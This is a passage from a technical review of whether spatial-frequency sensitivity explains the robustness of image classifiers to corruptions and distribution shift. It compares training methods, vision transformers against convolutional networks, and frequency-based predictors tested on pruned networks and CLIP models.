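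AutoAugment's advantage is larger on the mean corruption error, where the ordinary network scores 100 and lower is better. AutoAugment scored 64, noise training 98 and adversarial training 108. Adversarial training scored worse than the ordinary network even though it raised average accuracy by 4 points. Corruptions that the ordinary network handles well count heavily in this measure, because that network replaces AlexNet as the baseline. On fog, for instance, the adversarially trained network made almost three times as many errors as the ordinary one.

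A simple frequency account, in which training only shifts a model's sensitivity from one end of the spectrum to the other, cannot explain AutoAugment's results. AutoAugment raised accuracy by 31 points on impulse noise and by 13 on contrast, which lie at opposite ends of the spectrum. Its ImageNet heat map showed fairly low error across a wide range of low and middle frequencies, so the gains may reflect lower sensitivity overall. Yin and colleagues add that AutoAugment made the network less robust at some frequencies, and they expected benchmarks to need regular revision as new weaknesses were found.

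Later experiments confirmed that the trade-off occurs with more than one training recipe. Kireev and colleagues varied the radius of adversarial training, which is the largest change that the training allows to an image. Accuracy on fog fell steadily as the radius grew, from 88.5 per cent with no adversarial training to 77.5 at a radius of 0.1 and 54.1 at a radius of 1. Accuracy on contrast fell from 76.4 to 63.5 and 44.0 at the same radii. Even the smallest radius they tried, 0.01, lowered both. Accuracy on brightness fell by only 14 points over the whole range, so a general loss of accuracy explains less than half of the drop on fog. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 47.1 per cent to a peak of 85.1 at a radius of 0.2 and then declined.

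The best average, 83.4 per cent, came at a radius of 0.1, compared with 79.4 per cent at a widely used radius of 0.5. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) likewise reports that accuracy on almost all CIFAR-10 corruptions declines once the radius passes a small value. Some of the damage that earlier work attributed to adversarial training came from using too large a radius.

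Noise training also improved when Kireev and colleagues added noise to half of the training images instead of all of them and doubled its standard deviation. Average accuracy rose from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent. The network trained only on noisy images had done worse than the ordinary one on motion, defocus and zoom blur, but these losses disappeared with the change, so they were a side effect of the original recipe. Losses on fog and contrast shrank but remained, with accuracy of 78.7 per cent on fog, against 88.5 for ordinary training, and 66.3 per cent on contrast, against 76.4.

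AdvProp nearly avoids the loss on fog. It trains on clean and adversarial images together but normalises the two kinds separately inside the network. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, it scored 88.2 per cent on fog, almost level with ordinary training, and 77.0 per cent on Gaussian noise, against 47.1 for ordinary training. It still lost 8 points on contrast. This counts somewhat against the idea that fog is harmful only because it lowers contrast, since AdvProp lost accuracy on contrast but almost none on fog.

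Changing what the adversary may alter could also help. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) perturbs the parameters of a network that redraws the image, so the alterations look more like corruptions than like pixel noise. It reports that accuracy on each type of corruption improved as training progressed. This is weaker evidence than a gain over ordinary training on each type would be, because accuracy usually rises during any successful training. Krishnamachari and colleagues intervened more directly by penalising sensitivity at chosen frequencies.

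Average scores on CIFAR-10-C have also risen since 2019. Kireev and colleagues reached 89.6 per cent with an 18-layer network by combining a form of adversarial training with AugMix, which mixes several transformations of each image. This figure is not strictly comparable with AutoAugment's 86 per cent, because the two tests used different networks and slightly different sets of corruptions. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reported accuracy 3.69 points higher than the same form of adversarial training achieved without AugMix. The benefits were much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where standard adversarial training at its best radius raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent. These experiments end in 2023 and mostly concern small networks, so they do not show how well models score on corruption benchmarks in 2025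 and 2026, or whether the large pretrained models of those years still lose accuracy on fog when they gain it on noise.

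## Vision transformers against convolutional networks

Training on noise can make a network less sensitive to high frequencies, and changing its architecture might do the same. Until about 2020, nearly all strong image classifiers were convolutional networks. The vision transformer (ViT) then matched their accuracy, and several groups soon reported that it was also more robust. The proposed frequency-based explanation is that transformers depend less on high spatial frequencies, so disturbances at those frequencies harm them less.

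### How the two designs process an image

A convolution slides a small window of weights across the image, often 3 by 3 pixels, and takes the weighted sum of the values at each position. Along one row, weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 blur the picture, while weights of −1, 2 and −1 erase flat regions and leave edges. A convolution can therefore favour low or high frequencies, depending on the weights it learns in training. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in most of these comparisons, has about 50 layers and lowers the resolution in stages.

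A ViT first cuts the image into square patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. A patch of that size contains 768 values across three colour channels, and a learned linear map turns them into a list of numbers called a token. The network then alternates between self-attention layers, which mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks (MLPs), which process each token separately. Each attention layer and MLP adds its output to its input through a skip connection.

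Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens from learned projections of both. The softmax function exponentiates each token's scores and divides them by their sum, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ is a linear transformation of token j. Each output is therefore an average. Unlike the weights of a convolution, these weights change from image to image, can reach across the whole picture and are never negative.

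### Attention as a smoothing filter

Averaging makes tokens more alike. Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and the attention matrix is

A = [[0.7, 0.3], [0.3, 0.7]].

The new tokens are 0.7a + 0.3b and 0.3a + 0.7b. Their mean is still (a + b)/2, but their difference shrinks to 0.4(a − b). After 12 such layers, the difference would be about 1/60,000 of its original size.

In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) proved that repeatedly applying any softmax matrix makes the part of the signal that varies between tokens vanish relative to the part that is the same in all of them, even when each layer has a different matrix. They therefore call self-attention a low-pass filter.

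The theorem uses an unusually broad definition of "high frequency" that includes everything except the mean. With 196 tokens, that covers 195 of the 196 Fourier components, including a single slow wave from one side of the image to the other. The theorem does not imply that attention weakens fast waves more than slow ones. For example, each token in a row of four could give a weight of 0.45 to itself and to the token two places away, and 0.05 to each of the other two. Applying these weights once leaves an alternating pattern of +1, −1, +1, −1 with 80 per cent of its strength, but removes the slower pattern +1, 0, −1, 0 completely.

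Real transformers also have skip connections and learned value weights. Suppose a single number h represents the value weights in the two-token example, and the skip connection adds the input back. The layer then multiplies the mean by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.4h. With h = 1, the factors are 2 and 1.4, so the difference shrinks relative to the mean. With h = −0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference grows relative to the mean and the layer sharpens its input.

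Wang, Zheng and colleagues recognised that skip connections can stop high frequencies from vanishing, but argued that the share of high frequencies must still fall with depth. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) showed that this share need not fall. In a simplified transformer with the same weights in every layer, the outcome depends on the eigenvalues of the combined value and projection weights. They also found that features became smoother with depth in four trained ImageNet transformers, but less smooth in a small one trained on CIFAR. Although the architecture makes smoothing easy, whether it happens depends on training.

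*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) measures how individual layers change the frequencies in feature maps, the grids of internal values that each layer produces. It takes the Fourier transform of these maps and computes the ratio of the amplitude at the highest frequency to the amplitude at zero. In a ViT on ImageNet, MLP layers raised this ratio and attention layers almost always lowered it, with the exceptions in the early layers. In a ResNet, the ratio tended to grow. Park and Kim call attention a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter. The second label can only describe what trained convolutions tend to do, since a blur, which weakens high frequencies, is also a convolution.

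Smoothing is not clearly an advantage. Wang, Zheng and colleagues considered it a defect that kept deeper ViTs from becoming more accurate. They added a learned factor that strengthens the varying part of each attention matrix, and report gains of up to 1.1 per cent.

### From tokens to pixels

A frequency in a feature map differs from a spatial frequency in the image. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. A pattern across 14 tokens can complete at most 7 cycles, while a pattern across the 224 pixels can complete up to 112. All finer detail is inside the tokens, as a pattern among the 768 values of each patch.

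Vertical stripes show how much the two scales can differ. If the stripes complete u cycles across the image, they advance by u/14 of a cycle from one patch to the next. At u = 7 they advance by half a cycle, so neighbouring patches are negatives of each other and averaging them removes the stripes. At u = 112 they advance by eight full cycles, so every patch looks the same and averaging changes nothing. Perfect smoothing across tokens would therefore remove fairly broad stripes but preserve the finest stripes the pixels can represent. In general, waves of u and u + 14 cycles change in the same way from patch to patch.

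A ViT's response to fine detail therefore depends heavily on the first linear map, which turns patches into tokens. This map is a convolution with a 16-pixel window that moves 16 pixels at a time. It can keep or discard any pattern within a patch, and training determines which patterns it keeps. Attention may still affect the response in later layers, but the theorem about averaging does not establish that attention suppresses high frequencies in the image.

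A noise test provides better evidence about the role of input frequencies. Park and Kim added random noise in narrow frequency bands to the images and measured the loss of accuracy. The ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the ViT to low-frequency noise, which is the kind of reversal the frequency account predicts. The training was well matched, since both networks started from scratch and had 300 passes through the same data with the same optimiser and image augmentations. However, these training settings came from work on transformers, so they may not have suited the ResNet as well.

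Park and Kim infer from this test that low frequencies are informative to attention and high frequencies to convolutions. This is a claim about which frequencies the models rely on, but adding noise measures only how sensitive they are to noise at each frequency.

They also varied the smoothing within one architecture. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, they restricted attention to windows of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 tokens. The two versions had similar test error, but the 5 by 5 version was considerably more robust to corruptions. This fits the idea that averaging over more tokens protects a network. It doesn't show that the protection is specific to high frequencies, since a larger average also weakens other variation between tokens.

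### Heat maps and pretraining

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) uses 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images to compare Fourier heat maps of a large ViT, an ordinary ResNet-50 and Big Transfer (BiT), a scaled-up ResNet. The ViT and BiT trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, before training on standard ImageNet. The ResNet-50 trained only on standard ImageNet. The table gives percentiles of each network's error over all frequencies in the heat map, and its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

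| | ResNet-50 | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 26 | 388 | 305 |
| Accuracy on clean ImageNet (%) | 76 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| Heat-map error, 10th percentile (%) | 21.8 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Heat-map error, median (%) | 40.4 | 16.4 | 7.6 |
| Heat-map error, 95th percentile (%) | 63.6 | 24.9 | 15.1 |
| Mean corruption error | 76.7 | 58.3 | 45.5 |

The ViT misclassifies 15 per cent of clean images, but its heat-map error is lower than that at most frequencies, so the heat map presumably does not show ordinary error rates on a typical sample. Comparisons between the networks are more reliable than the absolute values.

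Attention does not explain most of the difference in the heat maps. The median error falls by 33 points from the ordinary ResNet to the ViT, and 24 of those points are the gap between the two convolutional networks, the ResNet and BiT. The ResNet failed mainly at high frequencies, while BiT and the ViT were robust to waves at most frequencies. Paul and Chen suggest that pretraining on more data and greater network width may explain the low sensitivity of BiT and the ViT.

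The ViT's mean corruption error is still 13 points lower than BiT's, although the two models had the same pretraining images and nearly the same accuracy. Their training differed in the optimiser and in the use of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. If the architecture is responsible for the gap, its effect is not limited to high frequencies. Masking random squares of an image removes content at every frequency, and at Paul and Chen's highest masking setting, BiT's accuracy fell from 79 to 52 per cent, while the ViT's fell only from 83 to 60.

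Another of their measurements is evidence against the architectural account. They computed the spectra of small adversarial perturbations for ResNet-50 and for smaller versions of BiT and the ViT. For a linear model, the smallest change that alters the decision is proportional to the weights, so its spectrum shows which frequencies the model is most sensitive to. The perturbations for ResNet-50 and BiT were concentrated at low frequencies, while those for the ViT covered almost the whole spectrum. By this measure, the convolutional networks' sensitivity was more biased towards low frequencies than the ViT's.

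The results for individual corruptions are also mixed. The ViTs consistently outperformed BiT at the highest severity of every corruption except contrast. Contrast is a low-frequency corruption, so this exception is consistent with ViTs being more sensitive to low frequencies. But the ViTs also outperformed BiT on fog and brightness, which are low-frequency corruptions too.

### Accuracy on filtered images

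Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, tested which frequencies networks rely on. They passed ImageNet-like test images through low-pass and high-pass filters of varying width and measured the accuracy of networks trained on unfiltered images. As the low-pass filter removed more detail, accuracy fell more sharply for the convolutional networks than for the ViTs. One ResNet-50 was more accurate than the large ViT when the low-pass filter was wide, but less accurate when it was narrow. Under high-pass filtering, the ViTs' accuracy fell most steeply.

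Both results indicate that ViTs rely more on low frequencies and convolutional networks more on high ones. (One sentence in the paper attributes a low-frequency bias to both, but this is evidently a mistake, since the abstract and conclusion link convolutional networks with high frequencies.) *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise reports, from tests with low-pass filtering, that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture.

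The amount of training data does not easily explain this difference. The ResNet-50 that did worse than the large ViT under the narrow filter was trained on about 940 million Instagram images, far more than the ViT. Benz and colleagues could not, however, rule out other differences between publicly available models as a cause.

Like a ViT, MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, but it mixes the tokens with an MLP whose weights can be negative and do not depend on the image. In the same tests, its accuracy under filtering followed the trend of the convolutional networks. Cutting an image into patches is therefore not enough to produce a ViT's reliance on low frequencies, and attention remains a plausible cause.

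The same network weakens the link from reliance to robustness. On ImageNet-C, Benz and colleagues obtained the following accuracies:

| | Clean ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Instagram images | 81.2 | 52.0 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 76.5 | 47.0 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 76.1 | 39.2 |

The two models in each pair have almost equal clean accuracy, so the gap between them on corrupted images is close to a difference in effective robustness. The ViT leads its ResNet by 7 points. The Mixer leads its ResNet by 8, even though the Mixer relies on frequencies in a similar way to a convolutional network. Whatever aspect of design or training gives the Mixer its advantage could also account for much of the ViT's.

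The pattern across corruptions also gives the account little support. Benz and colleagues found that the ViTs' advantage was larger on zoom blur and snow than on Gaussian noise. If insensitivity to high frequencies were the main reason, noise should show one of the largest gains. Zoom blur fits the account better, because it removes the fine detail that convolutional networks rely on more, but snow does not fit, because it is a low-frequency corruption.

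### Perturbations limited to one end of the spectrum

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) report the clearest reversal in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They computed an adversarial perturbation for each network, kept only its low or high frequencies, and added the result to the image. The low band contained 32 by 32 of the 224 by 224 frequency coefficients, or waves of up to about 16 cycles per image, and the high band contained 192 by 192. The results below give accuracy in per cent for perturbations that, before filtering, could change a pixel by at most 1 per cent of the brightness range.

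| | Clean images | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 40.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 50.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on Instagram images | 81.2 | 71.6 | 2.2 |

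The three plain ViTs did far better than every other network against high frequencies but were among the worst against low frequencies. The large ViT, for instance, beat the second ResNet by 45 points in the high-frequency test and lost to it by 21 in the low-frequency test. A general difference in robustness could not produce this reversal.

The sizes of these gaps are harder to interpret. Each network received its own perturbation, and the filter did not rescale what was left, so if a ResNet's perturbation contained little low-frequency power, the low-pass version was weak. The bands also differ in size, with about 2 per cent of the coefficients in one and 73 per cent in the other. Paul and Chen's finding that perturbations for convolutional networks are mostly low-frequency seems to conflict with these results. The type of attack may explain this, because Shao and colleagues limited the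 change to each pixel separately, which encourages many small changes of equal size and therefore more high-frequency power.

The hybrid in the fourth row of the table is the most informative about mechanism. It has the same 12 transformer layers and pretraining set as ViT-B/16, but its tokens come from the feature map of a ResNet instead of raw patches. With this change, accuracy rose from 56 to 79 per cent under low-frequency perturbations and fell from 33 to 7 per cent under high-frequency ones. If attention layers protected ViTs from high frequencies by averaging tokens, the hybrid should have kept much of that protection, since it has the same layers.

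The patch-grid calculation suggests why it did not. Once the first stage has encoded fine detail in each token's content, averaging between tokens does not necessarily remove it. Shao and colleagues propose a related explanation in which convolutional layers help a network learn edges and lines, which raise accuracy on clean images but are easy to disturb.

They also found some evidence that the attention layers help. T2T-ViT, another hybrid, repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its transformer layers. With 24 transformer layers instead of 14, its accuracy under weak high-frequency perturbations rose from 49.6 to 58.3 per cent. But the larger version was also wider, with about three times as many parameters, and its accuracy under low-frequency perturbations also rose, by 2 points.

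### Matched data and different training

When models are matched on training data, whether ViTs are still more robust than convolutional networks depends on the kind of shift. They are for adversarial perturbations that contain all frequencies. Shao and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT trained only on standard ImageNet with heavy data augmentation. The two were similar in size (25 million parameters for the ResNet and 22 million for DeiT-S) and in clean accuracy (77.6 and 77.7 per cent). Under a weak attack, DeiT-S classified 48.9 per cent of images correctly and the ResNet 28.2 per cent. Pretraining the ResNet on Instagram images did not help, as it then scored 24.7 per cent. Benz and colleagues also found that a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet resisted weak attacks better than a ResNet-50 with about the same clean accuracy.

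For some changes in the images themselves, pretraining mattered more than architecture. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Among models trained only on standard ImageNet, Paul and Chen measured 26.1 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-R for a small ViT, 25.3 for a ResNet-50 of similar size, and 32.7 for a smaller convolutional network with an added attention module. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised a ViT-B/16's accuracy from 28.2 to 41.8 per cent on ImageNet-R, and from 8.6 to 21.7 per cent on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong. Neither test set isolates a frequency band, so these gains can't be attributed to frequency without further measurements.

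Models trained on the same data can still differ in their training recipes. Shao and colleagues used public models that their developers had tuned separately, which makes it hard to tell whether a difference comes from the architecture or the recipe. They decided against the single training setting that Bai and colleagues had used for every model in 2021, because one setting may suit some architectures better than others. Park and Kim accepted that risk and trained their ResNet and ViT with the same recipe. Training the same networks with both separate and shared recipes would show how much the choice matters. None of the networks compared here is newer than 2022, so the results don't show whether the gap persists among those of 2025 and 2026.

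Park and Kim also combined the two architectures by replacing some of the convolutional blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention blocks, mainly at the ends of its stages. The resulting network outperformed convolutional networks on both CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. This is evidence that attention helps when the training recipe is the same, but since clean accuracy improved too, it isn't clear that the network gained effective robustness. Park and Kim also found that attention flattens the loss landscape, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss less, and they believe this flattening improves both accuracy and robustness.

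Evidence suggests that flatness matters even when the architecture stays the same. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a model towards weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Shao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained this way on ImageNet alone. It classified 63.4 per cent of images correctly under the weak attack, compared with 48.9 per cent for the standard ViT-B/16, which was pretrained on a larger dataset. The two models differ only in their training, and the 14.5-point difference between them is about 70 per cent of the gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50.

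## Whether frequency measures predict robustness in pruned networks and CLIP

Comparing a few transformers and convolutional networks cannot separate the effect of frequency from the effects of their other differences. With dozens of models, researchers can test whether a measure of how a model responds to frequency predicts its accuracy under shift, and whether it does so better than ID accuracy. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues ran this test in *Models Out Of Line*, using pruned and augmented networks on CIFAR-10 and 66 pretrained models on ImageNet. They describe their experiments as correlational, not causal.

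### Predictions along a path between two images

Their method extends a simpler one from *Spectral Bias in Practice*. There, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took two test images X₀ and X₁ and blended them pixel by pixel,

X(λ) = (1 − λ)X₀ + λX₁,

with λ rising from 0 to 1 in equal steps, usually 50 to 100 of them. They recorded the model's class probabilities at every step and took the one-dimensional Fourier transform of each class's probabilities along the path. The high-frequency fraction, a measure of function frequency, is the share of the total amplitude that lies above 0.05 cycles per step. To check the method, they applied it to artificial labels that contained a sine wave, and the fraction rose with the frequency of the wave.

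On CIFAR-10, they averaged the high-frequency fraction over 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs for each of the 45 combinations of two classes. More accurate networks had smaller fractions for same-class pairs and larger ones for different-class pairs. This held whether the accuracy came from longer training, a better architecture, more training images, augmentation or self-distillation (training a second network on the predictions of the first). Mixup, an augmentation that blends pairs of training images, widened the gap between the two averages and raised accuracy at low strengths, but narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy at high strengths.

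The pattern was less regular on ImageNet. Between-class fractions rose during training, but within-class fractions fell for some networks and rose for others. Classes with more varied images had higher fractions. These results all concern ID accuracy, and the researchers left robustness for later work.

*Models Out Of Line* changes the Fourier transform of an image instead of blending pixels. For an amplitude path, one transforms both images, keeps the phases of the first, and moves its amplitudes a₀ towards those of the second:

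a(λ) = (1 − λ)a₀ + λa₁.

An inverse transform then gives an image for each of 100 evenly spaced values of λ. A phase path keeps the amplitudes of the first image and moves its phases in the same way. The researchers used 5,000 random paths on CIFAR-10 and 7,000 on ImageNet.

Changing the amplitudes in a picture mostly preserves its meaning, while changing the phases destroys it, because of how edges form. A sharp edge appears where waves of many frequencies rise together. If some waves become stronger and others weaker, the edge may look softer or harsher, but the waves still rise at the same place. If each wave moves by a different distance, they no longer rise together and the edge dissolves. Photographs also have broadly similar amplitudes, which all fall roughly as 1/frequency, so exchanging them changes less. On ImageNet, altering the phases of the lowest 20 per cent of frequencies was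 enough to destroy the object, whereas the amplitude path altered every frequency. On CIFAR-10, both paths altered the lowest 40 per cent.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues computed two measures from each path. The high-frequency fraction is defined as before, with the threshold at five cycles per path, which is 10 per cent of the highest frequency that 100 steps can represent. It usually ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. The consistent distance is the position on the path of the first image that the model assigns to a different class from the original. It ranges from 1 to 100 and is often at least 40. The researchers expected a robust model to have a low high-frequency fraction and a high consistent distance.

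The high-frequency fraction is hard to interpret because it depends on whether a model's prediction changes at all, as well as on how abruptly it changes. A model whose prediction never changes scores 0. If a model with two classes gives the first class a probability of 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, its high-frequency fraction is 0.27, counting each frequency once. If the probability falls evenly from 1 to 0 over the 100 steps, the fraction is 0.31, although this change is smoother. The Fourier transform treats the path as a repeating signal, so a difference between the last prediction and the first counts as a sudden jump.

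Neither number shows which spatial frequencies a model is sensitive to, because each path changes many of them at once. A model with a low-frequency bias and one with a high-frequency bias could get the same score. An image with altered amplitudes is also a kind of corrupted image, so consistent distance is a small robustness test. If consistent distance predicts accuracy on other corruptions, the two may just have a common cause.

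### Pruned and augmented networks on CIFAR-10

Pruning deletes some of a network's weights, usually to make it smaller. Earlier experiments had shown that it could also raise accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the architecture and the pruning method. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues removed 50, 60, 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the weights from an 18-layer ResNet and two convolutional networks without skip connections, Conv8 and VGG16.

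They compared three families of methods:

- Traditional pruning removes the smallest weights during or after training.
- Rewinding alternates between training and pruning, and after each round it resets the remaining weights or the learning rate to an earlier value.
- Initialisation pruning leaves the random starting weights untrained and searches among them for a smaller network that already classifies well.

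For each architecture and family of methods, they fitted one line relating OOD accuracy to ID accuracy and one relating it to each of seven other measures. They then averaged R² over the three architectures. Six of the seven measures were the high-frequency fractions on pixel, amplitude and phase paths, within and between classes. The seventh was the Jacobian norm, which is the overall size of the output's response to tiny changes in the input.

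In-distribution (ID) accuracy predicted accuracy on brightness well, with an R² of at least 0.89 for every family of methods. On CIFAR-10.1, which is also a low-frequency shift by its power spectrum, the R² was 0.59 to 0.87. The within-class pixel measure did almost as well, with an R² of 0.79 to 0.88 on brightness and 0.66 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10.1. But for Gaussian noise, no measure had an R² above 0.25 with traditional pruning or rewinding. So the measures failed mostly where ID accuracy also failed, which is where a frequency measure would be most useful.

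Initialisation pruning made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions only. Among these networks, those that were more accurate on clean images tended to do worse on Gaussian noise. The amplitude measure had an R² of 0.47 here, but its slope had the wrong sign, with higher high-frequency fractions going with higher accuracy on noise. An effect confined to high-frequency corruptions fits the frequency account, but the researchers did not measure these networks' sensitivity one spatial frequency at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

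They then trained the same networks with no augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise. The table shows R² for ID accuracy and for the high-frequency fraction on amplitude paths, with the frequency band of each shift in brackets.

| Shift | No augmentation: ID accuracy | No augmentation: amplitude | AugMix: ID accuracy | AugMix: amplitude | Gaussian noise: ID accuracy | Gaussian noise: amplitude |
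|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (low) | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Brightness (low) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Contrast (low) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Defocus blur (middle) | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Pixelation (middle) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gaussian noise (high) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
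| Impulse noise (high) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The amplitude measure did better than ID accuracy in only 7 of the 21 comparisons, and never by more than 0.08. Its R² also rises and falls with that of ID accuracy, so on CIFAR-10 the measure seems mostly to reflect a network's general accuracy, which doesn't help explain effective robustness.

Augmentation changed which shifts were predictable. After training with Gaussian noise, the R² between ID accuracy and accuracy on that noise rose from 0.23 to 0.94. After training with AugMix, the R² for defocus blur rose from 0.34 to 0.98. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that a closer match between the spectra of the training data and the shifted data makes accuracy under the shift higher and easier to predict.

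Results from training on Gaussian noise are weak evidence that the spectrum matters, because the training images also match the noisy test images in almost every other respect. Yin and colleagues found that training on noise with the spectrum of fog lowered accuracy on fog, which conflicts with the general conclusion that the spectrum matters. Results from AugMix are also weak evidence, because it changes much more about the training images than their spectra. It may have helped with blur because the network learned to cope with varied images, whatever their frequencies.

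The differences between architectures are also unexplained. Without augmentation, Conv8 and VGG16 had higher effective robustness than the ResNet on several middle- and high-frequency corruptions. With augmentation, the architectures differed less. If frequency explains this, Conv8 and VGG16 should be less sensitive than the ResNet at those frequencies without augmentation, and the gap should be smaller with it. Fourier heat maps of the same networks could test both predictions.

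### CLIP and mixtures of its weights

CLIP models learn from images and their captions on the web. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained to make an image's encoding more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. To classify an image, one writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the caption whose encoding best matches the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on the labelled dataset. Zero-shot CLIP models have large effective robustness on several natural shifts from ImageNet.

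Fine-tuning a CLIP model on ImageNet raises its accuracy there but usually reduces its robustness. In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), fine-tuning raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, from 63.4 to 75.9 per cent, but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 48.7 to 44.2 per cent.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple way to avoid much of this loss. If θ₀ contains the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned one, they use

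θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

where the mixing weight α lies between 0 and 1. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives a useless model. It works here because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all the way along the line between them. A mixing weight of 0.5 was close to the best choice in most of their experiments. On the five shifted test sets, the mixtures improved on the zero-shot models by 1 to 9 points, and they also matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models' accuracy on ImageNet itself.

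In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 33 such models, made by mixing the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights of three CLIP vision transformers (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) in different proportions. They compared these with 28 standard ImageNet models and 5 that rank highly on ImageNet-C, typically because of data augmentation. The table gives R² with OOD accuracy, first within the CLIP set and then within the other 33. "Fraction" means the high-frequency fraction, and "distance" means the consistent distance.

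| Shift | CLIP: ID accuracy | CLIP: amplitude fraction | CLIP: amplitude distance | CLIP: phase fraction | Others: ID accuracy | Others: amplitude fraction | Others: amplitude distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes) | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
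| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Within the CLIP set, the amplitude fraction reached 0.9 or more on five of the eight shifts, and it predicted accuracy under shift better than ID accuracy did on every shift except ImageNetV2. It predicted almost nothing for models outside the set. The phase fraction also did well within the CLIP set, where models with lower fractions were more accurate under shift, but among the other models higher fractions went with higher accuracy. A property that makes models robust should not have opposite effects in different model families.

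Consistent distance on amplitude paths predicted robustness better outside the CLIP set. Its R² for the 33 other models was at least 0.67 on every shift in the table except ImageNet-A. Over all 66 models, it ranged from 0.74 to 0.87. These results are more persuasive than the higher values within the CLIP set because the other models came from many architectures and training runs. The researchers still conclude that no single measure, including ID accuracy, is the best predictor for every shift.

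### Dependence among the CLIP models

The 33 models come from only three pairs of endpoints, so a correlation across them is weaker evidence than one across 33 separately trained models. Changing the mixing weight α changes both a model's accuracy and its response to altered amplitudes, so the two can move together even if neither affects the other. This alone would not guarantee a high R², because accuracy under shift usually rises and then falls as α increases, and a measure that only rose with α would fit it poorly. But other properties of the original CLIP model, such as features it learned from web images and loses during fine-tuning, could follow the same curve.

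Differences between the three CLIP models may matter more than fine-tuning. The zero-shot ViT-B/32 averages 48.7 per cent accuracy on the five natural shifts, while Wortsman and colleagues list 73.3 per cent for a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. The gap of about 25 points is more than five times the 4.5 points that ViT-B/32 lost in fine-tuning.

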